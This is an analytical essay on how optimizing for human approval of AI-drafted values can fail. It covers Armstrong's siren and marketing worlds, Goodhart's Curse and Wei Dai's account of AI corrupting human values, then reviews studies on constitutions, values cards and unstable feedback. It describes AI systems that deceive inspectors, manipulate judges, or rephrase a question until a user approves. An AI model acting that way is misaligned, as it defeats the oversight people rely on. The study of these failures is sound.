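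Armstrong uses "inspection criteria" to mean everything the inspectors bring to the task, including their values, how they look around a world, which first impressions they follow up, the measures they use to summarize what they find, and any clever plans for detecting cheating. Even with such plans, the criteria are far simpler than a universe, so the AI only has to satisfy a fairly short list of requirements and can fill the rest of the universe with anything.

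### The same world without the designer

A siren world is a possible world even if no evil AI exists to design it. Inspectors who would approve it if the AI showed it to them would also approve it if a mindless search found it. Armstrong had in mind a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that involved something like such a search. A search that covers every possible world will reach the siren worlds, and it will return one of them if nothing else scores higher.

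With the AI present, the failure is adversarial. Without it, the same world wins by selection alone, and the failure is extremal.

Armstrong concedes that siren worlds may be rare. Each needs both its horrors and a vast apparatus to conceal them, whereas a good world needs neither, so good worlds may well outnumber siren worlds among those that pass inspection. He worries more about what he calls a marketing world, the world that scores highest at impressing the inspectors. It has no hidden evil and no intent behind it, but it may be terrible in every respect that doesn't affect the score.

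A good world is unlikely to be a marketing world, because its inhabitants have more worthwhile things to do than impress an observer. In reply to a critic, Armstrong imagined two superintelligences competing for an inspector's approval. One looks after independently happy people, whom it doesn't force to do much. The other has puppets that can act out any feeling on demand, and the inspector can't tell that they are puppets. If both superintelligences know the inspector's scale, the puppets will probably score higher, whatever the scale is.

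### Adding filters

Armstrong argues that adding checks does not solve the problem, because the inspection criteria already include all of them. If one program summarizes each world and discards the unpromising ones, a second program audits the rest, and a person looks over whatever remains, the search will return the world that does best on all three checks together. Likewise, if the hospital has a lawyer read the drafts after the panel, the winning draft will be one that also appeals to lawyers.

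This argument is too pessimistic about checks that only pass or fail a draft. If a billion drafts include a thousand good ones, and three independent checks each pass 90 per cent of good drafts and 1 per cent of bad ones, about 729 good drafts and 1,000 bad ones survive. A survivor picked at random is good 42 per cent of the time, compared with one in a million before the checks. Armstrong's objection applies when the hospital ranks the survivors by score and takes the top one, because it is then selecting for whatever most raises scores on all three checks. It also applies if the checks share a weakness. For example, the lawyer, like each ratifier, may read a vague draft in their own way.

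### From worlds to statements of values

A statement of values offers a deceiver far fewer opportunities than a universe does. Twelve people can read all of a two-page text, so nothing can be hidden in a part they haven't seen. The text also has less time to influence them than a world that someone explores for years. But there are still enough possible short texts that some are very strange. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible strings of 100 words. Almost all of them are gibberish, but the rest still far outnumber the texts any panel could imagine.

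The consequences of a short text are much harder to inspect. The rule "The software shall keep patients calm while they wait" is easy to read and sounds good, but software following it might tell a man with chest pain to breathe slowly and stay in his chair. If a rule leads to a serious mistake in one conversation in a thousand, and the panel tries it on 50 randomly chosen conversations, the panel has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. A hospital that answers 2,000 questions a day would then have about two such mistakes a day. In this respect the panel is worse off than Armstrong's inspectors, who can at least see the whole outcome.

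A recent theorem suggests how much a text might have to specify. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model a designer who conveys preferences to a very capable agent through a limited number of bits. The agent derives a proxy for those preferences and picks whatever plan scores highest on it. To keep the expected result above a safety threshold T, the proxy must carry at least

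D / p bits of information about the designer's preferences.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that it could bring about any particular outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no variables whose probabilities of a yes are T and B. B is the average true value from optimizing a goal unrelated to human preferences, plus half a standard deviation. If T is 0.5, B is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A 5,000-word statement has roughly 240,000 bits, at eight bits a character.

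Marklund and colleagues mention constitutions, written principles for an AI system, as one possible source of the proxy, but applying their theorem to drafted values overstates the problem. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about any other. A second theorem relaxes this only by grouping outcomes with the same value into clusters, which remain independent of one another. An AI system given a statement of principles has usually learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which also contains information about what people want. The theorems also concern goals defined in terms of outcomes. A principle such as "wait until a doctor has spoken to the patient" applies directly to an action and gives the system less reason to look for strange routes to a high score.

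### Two kinds of extremal failure

Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure "model insufficiency" when the learned rule was only approximately right to begin with. The rule leaves out factors that have little effect in ordinary cases but a large effect in extreme ones, as when someone fits a curve with too few terms because the missing terms hardly mattered in the available data.

For the hospital, let s be the number of worked cases in a draft, and suppose the panel has learned from short drafts that more cases make better principles. It rates a draft U = s, when the true quality is

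V = s − s²/40,

because the cases begin to contradict one another. At four cases the rating is 4 and the quality 3.6, so the panel has little reason to doubt its rule. Quality peaks at 10 when the draft has twenty cases. With forty cases, it is back at zero and the rating is 40.

The other version, a change in regime, can make a rule fail even if it was exactly right for the cases people learned it from. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Similarly, a panel might read drafts of up to twenty pages carefully and rate longer ones by their summaries. Approval would then track the quality of the principles in the shorter drafts and the quality of the summary in the longer ones. More data on short drafts would not reveal this change, whereas a better-fitted rule might have caught a problem caused by model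 insufficiency.

A limit on what is possible can do the same damage, as in Garrabrant's disc of drafts with U² + V² < 100. Suppose that quality tends to be 0.8 times approval. The line for this trend meets the edge of the disc at an approval of 7.8 and a quality of 6.2. Beyond that point, the edge keeps quality below the trend. A draft with an approval of 9 can have a quality of at most 4.4, and one with an approval of 9.9 at most 1.4. The correlation across all the drafts can stay just as strong, because hardly any of them lie near the edge.

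### A value that nobody inspects

Model insufficiency can also occur when the panel overlooks a value. Suppose the hospital's principles divide ten units of the software's effort among five goods: accuracy, kindness, speed, privacy, and getting emergencies to a doctor. Quality V is the sum of the square roots of the five amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The panel checks the first four goods closely but never thinks to ask about emergencies, so its approval U is the sum of the first four square roots.

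The best draft gives each good two units, for a quality of 5√2 = 7.07 and an approval of 4√2 = 5.66. The draft that maximizes approval gives 2.5 units to each good the panel can see and nothing to emergencies. Its approval rises to 6.32, but its quality falls to the same figure.

The last column below makes the fifth good indispensable by replacing the square root for emergencies with a natural logarithm, which falls without limit as the amount approaches zero.

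| Units for emergencies | Approval | Quality | Quality if the fifth good is indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.66 | 7.07 | 6.35 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.29 | 6.61 | 3.99 |
| 0.01 | 6.32 | 6.42 | 1.72 |
| 0 | 6.32 | 6.32 | No lower limit |

Moderate pressure does little harm in the square-root version. Taking the first unit away from emergencies raises approval by 0.34 and lowers quality by 0.07, while taking the last tenth of a unit raises approval by 0.03 and lowers quality by 0.28. The damage is much worse if the fifth good is indispensable, but the panel sees nothing unusual because its ratings are identical in both versions.

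*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and a robot keeps increasing a measure that counts only some of them. If this process settles, every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could give up more of it in exchange for an attribute that the measure counts.

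Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state isn't necessarily bad. In the square-root version, the loss stops at 0.75. They show that the loss can grow arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. The lowest possible value of an uncounted attribute must be low enough, and for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set. Roughly, the second condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, often because of diminishing returns. In their example, a website ranks content by advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but ignores diversity and the well-being of its community. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes in the measure.

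They offer two remedies. The robot could keep every uncounted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in the measure is a real gain. The hospital would then have to keep current practice in everything the panel doesn't examine, which is hard to specify without a list of those things. Alternatively, people could revise the measure as they go, always counting the attributes that matter most at the margin. Once emergencies are down to one unit and the other goods have 2.25 each, a little more effort on emergencies is worth 1.5 times as much as the same effort elsewhere, so a panel that chose its four goods afresh would now include emergencies.

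The guarantee for this second method holds only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and if people know what they care about. A panel that has never thought of emergencies will not add them to its list until a patient is harmed, and if the hospital adopts its principles in a single vote, the panel may not get another chance to add them.

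### How common are the bad worlds?

Readers of Armstrong's argument disagreed about whether a high score is evidence that a world is worse in other ways. One granted that the world that seems best is probably not the best, but argued that it need not be worse than an average acceptable world. If seeming good and being good were unrelated among acceptable worlds, picking the highest scorer would turn out as well on average as picking at random. Another reader answered that a search will sacrifice real goodness whenever doing so makes a world seem better, so the correlation between seeming good and being good may gradually turn negative among very impressive worlds.

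In the example with five goods, both seem to have been partly right. If a proposer divides the ten units at random, with every division equally likely, approval and quality have a correlation of 0.45, and the average draft has a quality of 6.42. A little selection should therefore help. But the draft with the highest possible approval has a quality of 6.32, slightly worse than the average. The previous section's result, that heavy selection can do no worse than choosing at random, doesn't apply here because it requires errors that are independent of quality. Here the error is the missing value of the fifth good, which draws on the same ten units as the other four.

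So the critic is nearly right about the square-root version, where an unlimited search does about as well as a random choice. If the fifth good is indispensable, however, a random draft averages 5.36 and the approval-maximizing draft is unboundedly bad. The disagreement depends less on how many marketing worlds exist than on whether people could do without the things they forget to check.

Armstrong replied with an example in which one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. If one draws 10^102 worlds and keeps the top scorer, the draw almost certainly includes an acceptable world and has only about a one in 10^18 chance of including a dangerous one. With 10^120 worlds, that chance rises to 63 per cent, and a dangerous world gets the top score whenever one is drawn. An intermediate size of search is therefore best. The critic said this made the argument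 clearer but still saw no reason to think that highly optimized worlds are usually worse.

Armstrong also proposed calling a world acceptable if it seemed really good, then choosing at random among the acceptable worlds instead of taking the one with the top score. Another reader suggested taking the first acceptable world that the search finds, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than his plan for a limited search. With his numbers, this method picks a dangerous world about once in 10^20 attempts, however long the search could have continued.

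He suggested a further restriction, to futures that depend on 25 real yes-or-no decisions. This leaves about 33 million worlds, so few that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them, provided that none of the decisions switches on an AI that is itself trying to satisfy the inspectors. The critic noticed that the remedy also relies on the futures being realistic. Realistic futures are ones that people might bring about, and people mostly try to bring about things they value, so the restriction implicitly adds a second judgement of what is good. This seems to be an advantage. For the hospital, the restriction would mean starting from principles that other hospitals have already tried.

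A theorem from Marklund and colleagues supports limited search in a different setting. They penalize an agent for moving away from a default behavior that uses no information about the agent's surroundings or the designer's preferences. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some strength of penalty give a better expected result than the default, however few bits the designer can send. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", establishes that a safe amount of optimization exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

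A panel can't carry out a dangerously wide search by itself. If it rated a draft every two minutes for eight hours a day, it would need about 114 years to rate ten million. A search that wide needs a program that predicts the panel's ratings, and that program is a ratifier model. Armstrong's argument doesn't need such a model in principle, because he imagines that the inspectors' verdict on every world is already available. In practice, human readers are slow enough to provide fairly good protection against the danger he describes.

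### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky named the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse "Goodhart's Curse". In *Goodhart's Curse*, he describes an AI that pursues a measure U that its designers hoped would match their true values V. The AI does not try to achieve V or to thwart the designers. But very high values of U are especially likely where U overstates V, so a powerful search for high U is in effect a search for the designers' mistakes. A more powerful AI searches a larger space and finds smaller mistakes.

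As with the draft about gene therapy, the search favours the options whose value is estimated least accurately. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, five actions are worth 10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. One of the bad actions gets the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

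An honest proposer might avoid this by treating votes as evidence of what the ratifiers really want, which would give it a reason to listen when they object. Yudkowsky replies that somebody must still define "what they really want", and the curse then applies to that definition. For example, an AI's target might be whatever human brains most want, as revealed by some formal procedure. While it knew little about brains, it would treat human protests as evidence and behave cautiously. If it later scanned a brain in detail and concluded that giving everyone heroin best met the target, it would no longer be uncertain about the target, so protests would give it no new information.

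Yudkowsky admits that nobody has convincingly written out when the curse applies, and that choosing the highest score remains the best policy when measure and goal are jointly normal and positively correlated. He also notes that an AI that maximized smiles might fill space with microscopic smiling faces and produce no happiness, whereas an AI that maximized human happiness would produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, though only a tiny fraction of the possible number. He takes this asymmetry as a hint that the curse might apply when the highest peak of U is low in V while the peak of V is only moderately high in U. In the five-goods example, likewise, the best draft scores 5.66 with the panel, which is above the random-draft average of 5.14 but below the score of the draft that neglects emergencies.

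### Corruption of the judge

A siren world passes inspection and also leads the inspector to want what it contains, so he judges it by a standard he acquired from inspecting it. The computer engineer Wei Dai has described this danger as a general problem for people who use AI, and he distinguishes unintentional from intentional corruption of human values.

An AI that is sincerely trying to help can still corrupt people's values unintentionally. Dai suspects that human values are a sensible guide only in the kinds of situations people are used to, much as an image classifier can fail on pictures unlike those it was trained on. An AI might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can develop, or offer them options as hard to resist as an addictive game. Even an AI that only tries to find out what people like best may, in effect, be searching for inputs on which their judgement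 fails. If people ask it for moral arguments, it may find some that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

Intentional corruption requires an AI that serves somebody else, or its own ends, and wants to change its target's values. Dai thinks the attacker has an advantage because it can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the new values. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to write a reliable test for that. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but it would also stop the target from learning anything.

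Some researchers objected that people can reason explicitly as well as react, and that they often notice when an intuition and an argument disagree. Dai accepted that this is a safeguard but pointed out that the intuition and the argument can both be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe. He offered cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples of people exploiting this weakness without AI. The objection has some weight for a panel that reads two pages and can wait overnight before judging them, since its members have time to become suspicious.

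A more philosophical objection is that if someone's values give an arbitrary answer about an unfamiliar future, perhaps that is their answer. This is close to the claim that whatever people approve is good. Dai had no complete reply, but he thought some values plainly less arbitrary than others. A value that someone has held since childhood, or can defend with a deep argument, is more plausibly theirs than one put into their brain by a stray cosmic ray. The same difficulty affects V in the hospital. If a draft changes the ratifiers while they read it, "the standard the ratifiers are trying to apply" could mean their standard before or after reading. Asking them again a month later would help only if the effect of the draft had worn off by then.

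## Two systems that draft values and ask people to endorse them

Since Armstrong described his imaginary inspectors, researchers have built systems in which a language model drafts statements of values and real people judge them. One system condenses strangers' comments into principles, and people then choose between finished lists of principles. Another interviews a person and writes a statement for that person to endorse. Neither system has aims of its own, so any failure has to come from how the statements are drafted and judged.

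### Principles drawn from people's reasons

Developers can train a chatbot on a constitution, a set of written principles. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposed Grounded Constitutional AI, a method for drafting a constitution from many people's views. The paper compared it with an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses a language model to guess which principles would explain people's recorded choices between pairs of chatbot answers.

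The guesses can easily be wrong. In one record, a user complains of having "a flurk in my glooben", and both answers are polite requests for an explanation. The annotator preferred the longer one because they found the other's request to rephrase the question in English dismissive. A model might wrongly infer from this choice that people like detail.

Grounded Constitutional AI therefore uses the reasons that annotators wrote down. It also uses a survey in which people described how an AI should behave in general. It has four steps:

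1. A language model rewrites each reason or survey answer as one or more general principles.
2. A program converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the principles that lie close together.
3. A language model summarizes the five principles nearest the centre of each group as a single principle.
4. The program scores the summaries and keeps the best five from each source, which makes a constitution of ten.

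The two sources need different scores. For a principle that comes from annotators' reasons, a language model applies it to past pairs of answers, abstaining where it is irrelevant. If the principle is relevant to r pairs and picks the answer people preferred in c of them, its score is

c / (r + 9).

A principle that is relevant to 91 pairs and right about 70 of them scores 0.70, while one that is relevant to only three pairs scores 0.25 even if it is right about all three. The formula therefore gives low scores to rules for rare emergencies. Bell and colleagues added the survey partly because they know that everyday conversations rarely raise questions of safety.

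There are no past choices against which to test survey principles, so the program ranks each group by how close together its members lie, as a rough sign of consensus. But three people who happen to phrase an idea alike can form a tighter group than three hundred who phrase the same worry differently.

These scores are close to a crude ratifier model. They draw on what people preferred or said in the past, but unlike the Habermas Machine, they don't predict how anyone would vote on a finished text. Bell and colleagues warn against treating the scores as support, because the people behind the data never saw the principles. They describe the output as a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify, and say their method has no procedure for doing so.

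### Two surveys with different verdicts

Bell and colleagues recruited 101 American adults online. They showed 51 of them both constitutions in full, in random order, and asked which one they preferred.

| Question | New constitution | Rival | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Preference for governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Better moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
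| More coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| More acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

Bell and colleagues report the last two results as win rates of 74 and 71 per cent, but those figures exclude people who saw no difference. Only about half of all participants thought the new constitution was more coherent or more widely acceptable. The majorities for personal use and for governing AI are much clearer.

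The other 50 participants each rated six separate principles, three from each list, on a five-point scale, without seeing a whole constitution. The rival's principles scored slightly higher on all nine measures, including personal agreement (4.57 against 4.44). Most of these gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap was 0.25 points, for fairness.

Bell and colleagues report only one significant difference among the seven qualities they asked about, although their published intervals also exclude zero for "faithfulness", a principle's resistance to distortion. Two tables in their appendix list different source constitutions for six of the twenty principles, and the published averages use the labels from one of them. With the other table's labels, the fairness gap would still be about 0.2 points, but the faithfulness gap would shrink to about 0.13.

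The two surveys conflict much less than they seem to, because one asked people to rate principles separately and the other asked them to compare whole lists. People have little reason to object to "Directly answer the user's specific request" when they read it alone, but those who read the rival constitution's whole list may notice that none of its ten principles mentions truth, harm or fairness. Participants' explanations fit this account. Accuracy came up in 19 of the 51 explanations of personal preference, and all 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution. Yet when people rated principles separately, the one requiring factual information came only tenth out of twenty.

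A hospital that voted on its principles one at a time could make the same mistake. Its panel might approve ten good rules about courtesy and clear language, each with an average rating of 9, without anyone asking what the software should do about chest pain. The panel in the earlier example also forgot about emergencies when it checked four goods, but here the format of the vote hides the omission. The panel would be more likely to notice it when comparing complete drafts, provided that at least one draft covered the missing subject.

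Comparing whole lists can mislead people too. The new constitution includes a principle about "upholding ethical standards", and the rival has nothing similar. The vote of 43 to 2 on moral grounding may partly reflect that phrase, which doesn't tell a chatbot which standards to uphold. When people rated the principles separately, the two lists scored almost the same for moral grounding (3.90 and 3.96).

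### How the trained models behaved

Bell and colleagues also trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, one on each constitution. They gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers and sorted the answers by theme. The model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 per cent for the other. None of its answers contained misinformation, compared with 7 per cent of the other model's. The two models performed almost identically on standard tests of knowledge and social bias.

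This second measure of quality matches the judgment of the people who compared whole lists, so their preference seems to have reflected a real difference in quality. But the prompts tested exactly what the rival list leaves out, and the researchers classified the answers themselves. With everyday requests, the difference might have disappeared or favoured the rival list.

It's also unclear which part of the method explains the result. The rival method used only comparisons between answers, while the new constitution also drew on the general survey. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5 per cent of survey responses but only 0.7 per cent of annotators' reasons, and words related to safety appeared in 10.7 and 2.5 per cent respectively. The rival method might have done just as well if five principles from the survey had been added to its list, even if it still guessed at people's reasons.

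### Why a choice between two drafts is a weak test

Choosing between two drafts applies very little selection pressure. In the normal model used for the hospital, where quality and error vary equally, the higher-rated of two drafts has an expected rating of 0.80 and an expected quality of 0.40. The rating overstates quality by 0.40 on average, compared with 1.77 for the highest-rated of 100 drafts. On the scale Gao and colleagues used to measure optimization, a choice between two drafts is 0.19 and a choice among 100 is 3.6.

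So the survey can't show whether approval would remain a good guide under heavier selection. If a developer generated a thousand constitutions by this method and kept the one people liked best, it might consist largely of phrases as vague as "upholding ethical standards". This extremal failure could happen without dishonesty or a ratifier model.

More selection took place before anyone voted. The clustering step produced 622 groups, and scoring eliminated all but a handful. Any error in the scores therefore affected the draft before participants saw it. They could reject the draft, but they could not recover a good principle that the program had discarded.

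### A card written for its own judge

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, involved people much earlier in the process. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one asked which weapons the rioters of 6 January had used.

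A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider when it replies. If the participant offered a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to at the time. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that somebody pays attention to when choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend may check that it is open, which is only a practical concern, and that it suits an intimate conversation, which expresses a value.

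The chatbot used the interview to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied. About 97 per cent ended up with a card, and the whole process took a median of 15 minutes.

Most of them were happy with the result:

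- 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process.
- 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants.
- 70.3 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values.

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people who voted on short written statements instead of being interviewed. The people who had been interviewed gave higher ratings on every relevant question.

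How much these endorsements show depends on what the card is for. Suppose a chatbot interviews a nurse at the hospital and writes that, before discussing a prognosis, she notices whether the patient has someone with them. Nobody is better placed to say whether that is true of her, so if V is the accuracy of the description, her approval is probably a good measure of V. But the hospital wants rules for its software, and her approval of a description of herself is much weaker evidence that software following it would treat patients well. Klingefjord and colleagues recognize part of this problem, noting that the best values for an AI system in a therapeutic role may differ from those of a human therapist.

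### Asking until the answer is yes

The interview gives the proposer, a chatbot, a simple model of the ratifier. The chatbot uses what it has learned about a person to write a card they will recognize as their own. This seems harmless when it makes the card more accurate, but it's more worrying when the chatbot can also change the question.

In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a Christian participant began by saying that abortion was murder. After several questions, the chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users, and asked whether she was satisfied with it as it was.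 She said no. The chatbot then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and submitted the card unchanged.

Her approval rose while the card stayed the same, which is a causal failure. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because the cards were collected to guide a model that many people would use. This doesn't require a hidden aim, since a system instructed to check whether a user is satisfied may keep rephrasing the question until it gets a yes. The card may well be better than the rule she wanted, because a chatbot that supported only one religion would be unfair to most of its users, but the card isn't the rule she approved. Klingefjord and colleagues chose this conversation because it began with the most ideological response in the study, so others may have gone more smoothly.

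Repeated asking can make approval less informative even if the chatbot never misleads anyone. Suppose that 70 per cent of first drafts are accurate and that everyone approves an accurate card the first time they see it. People with an inaccurate card approve it 20 per cent of the time each time they are asked, out of politeness or fatigue. If the chatbot asks once, 76 per cent of participants approve, and 92 per cent of the approved cards are accurate. If it asks up to three times without improving the card, the chance that an inaccurate card is approved rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. Now 85 per cent of participants approve, but only 83 per cent of the approved cards are accurate. A hospital that chose between these two versions of the chatbot by approval rate would pick the one that asks up to three times.

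A figure like 89 per cent is hard to interpret without also knowing how many people would have endorsed a card that didn't fit them. Two of the study's results are relevant. When the card written for a participant closely resembled one already in the collection, the system showed them the existing card instead. This left 85 distinct values for 500 participants, so most people shared a card with somebody else. In a later check, 95 per cent said the merged card represented them well.

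In another part of the study, participants saw cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the ones they thought it wise to apply to their own question. They selected 38.2 per cent of the cards from their own question and 38.3 per cent of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply beyond the situation in which people expressed them. That may be right, especially as the system had picked cards similar to each participant's own. But cards broad enough to suit almost any question would produce the same figures. Giving some participants a card from someone who disagreed with them would help separate the two explanations.

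### Stories about becoming wiser

A collection of cards doesn't settle what to do when values conflict, so Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which values were wiser than others and used the answers to build a "moral graph". They call one value wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else.

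Participants found it hard to judge in the abstract whether one value was wiser than another, so GPT-4 wrote stories to illustrate the change. It first identified pairs of values in which one might be a wiser version of the other. For each pair, it wrote down what both values were really about, what the move from the first to the second clarified, and how the things to attend to changed. In one example, somebody who wanted to instil discipline realizes that the real goal was personal growth, and that curiosity can be a stronger motive for it. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second.

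GPT-4 was told to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so every story favoured one answer. Suppose that without a story, 45 per cent of people would call curiosity wiser, 45 per cent would choose discipline, and the rest would be unsure. If a story adds ten points to the side it favours, 55 per cent will approve a move from discipline to curiosity, but 55 per cent would also have approved the reverse move if the story had favoured it. The direction of the arrow then depends on which story the language model writes. Recruiting more participants wouldn't help, because they would all read the same story and be biased in the same direction.

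The finished graph had 100 arrows and only one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that ordinary people can agree on a coherent order. The same pattern could also appear if the language model was consistent about which value it put at the end of a story. They could test this by showing half the participants each story in reverse. The researchers accept that the method is open to bias from the model and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people.

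The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages. A value gains more from beating one that has beaten others than from beating one that nobody preferred. They hoped this would bring forward the views of people with relevant experience, and one case was encouraging. In 60 conversations about abortion, participants mentioned that they had had one or had considered it, and their most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, that value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. We would expect this if other participants recognized the wisdom of people with experience. But this is only one value, and it may have risen because GPT-4 writes especially persuasive stories about autonomy.

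### Claims about resistance to manipulation

Klingefjord and colleagues call a process robust if a resourceful outsider would struggle to steer it towards values the outsider chose. They argue that a campaign can easily spread a slogan, but that faking a card is harder because people would have to know what someone who lives by the value it describes pays attention to. They also had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, and found no correlation between these ratings and whether participants later felt that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

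This shows that people who began with slogans were as satisfied as everyone else, but not that the process resists influence, because an interviewer that could talk anybody into accepting a milder card would produce the same result. The claim also covers only well-meaning participants, such as people who repeat a slogan without much thought. Klingefjord and colleagues leave deliberate attackers to other safeguards. They also focus mainly on outside influence, but the language model that conducts the interview and writes the stories has far more opportunity to influence participants than any campaign.

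Their other evidence is a figure of 89 per cent, which they describe in two ways. In one passage, participants saw their own value placed between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that the position was fair. In another, 89 per cent of the people whose value had lost endorsed the winner over their own. The second result would be much stronger, because a person can accept the outcome of a vote as fair and still think the majority was wrong.

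### Answers that change from one day to the next

An endorsement is poor evidence of someone's values if they would have answered differently a week later or to an equivalent wording. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the human feedback used to train AI systems has this weakness. They draw on two ideas from behavioural research. People sometimes express a "non-attitude", an answer to a question on which they have no opinion, because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. At other times they construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. This is why people choose differently depending on whether a doctor describes a treatment as having 90 per cent survival or 10 per cent mortality.

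Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two existing datasets in which people had given scores out of 100. One was PRISM, whose survey also supplied the general principles for Grounded Constitutional AI. The other was PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful requests were. Among pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of the PRISM pairs and 36 per cent of the PluriHarms pairs. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

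These people were judging chatbot answers and harmful requests, so the rates may not carry over to statements of values. The kind of instability probably matters more than the exact rate. In 44 cases, a PRISM annotator had given very different scores to an identical exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 that involved greetings or similar small talk as non-attitudes. Only four concerned moral or political questions, and they attributed three of those to constructed preferences and one to a real but unsettled view. This evidence is thin, and the pattern is partly a result of their method, because they asked whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content. But it suggests that people who judge drafted values usually have something to express, and that the wording of the draft influences what they express.

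The hospital could measure that influence by giving half its panel one wording of a principle and the other half an equivalent wording. If the two versions average 7.8 and 6.6, a draft that wins by half a point may have won because of its phrasing.

Unstable answers don't necessarily cancel out across a large group. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the results more lenient. Part of the effect may come from the scale, since somebody who rates nearly everything 100 will look very consistent. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better model.

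The idea of constructed preferences raises a difficulty for the interviews in particular. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, and count this in the method's favour. The interview may have uncovered a value that was already there or helped to create one. If it created one, it changed the judge as well as the draft, much as a siren world does. The hospital could test this by having a second interviewer, with different habits of questioning, talk to the same nurse some weeks later. If she endorsed two cards that gave conflicting advice about prognoses, the hospital would learn little about either card from her endorsement.

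### From approved words to behaviour

Wording also matters when a model applies a principle. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a language model 185 principles, one at a time, and had it use each one to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations. On average, its choices matched the answers people had preferred 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Nobody rated the principles themselves, so the study measures how well a principle reproduces human choices, not how much people like it.

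Positively worded principles, such as an instruction to choose the most reliable answer, matched human preferences better than negatively worded ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as being 27 per cent more likely to match, but odds are not probabilities. If negative principles matched people's choices 55 per cent of the time, an odds ratio of 1.27 would mean that positive ones matched about 61 per cent of the time. Subject matter may explain some of the difference, because the study mostly compared different principles, not two wordings of the same one. Principles that told the model to be cautious about medical and financial advice were among the worst performers.

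Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on 58 principles from a constitution published by the AI company Anthropic. For each principle, another language model judged whether the trained model's answers were better than those of a baseline model that had not been trained on the constitution. The trained model won 63 per cent of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62 per cent on caution about medical advice, but only 29 per cent on equal rights and 25 per cent on putting humanity first. Across all the principles it won 45.5 per cent, so on average it followed the constitution slightly less well than the baseline.

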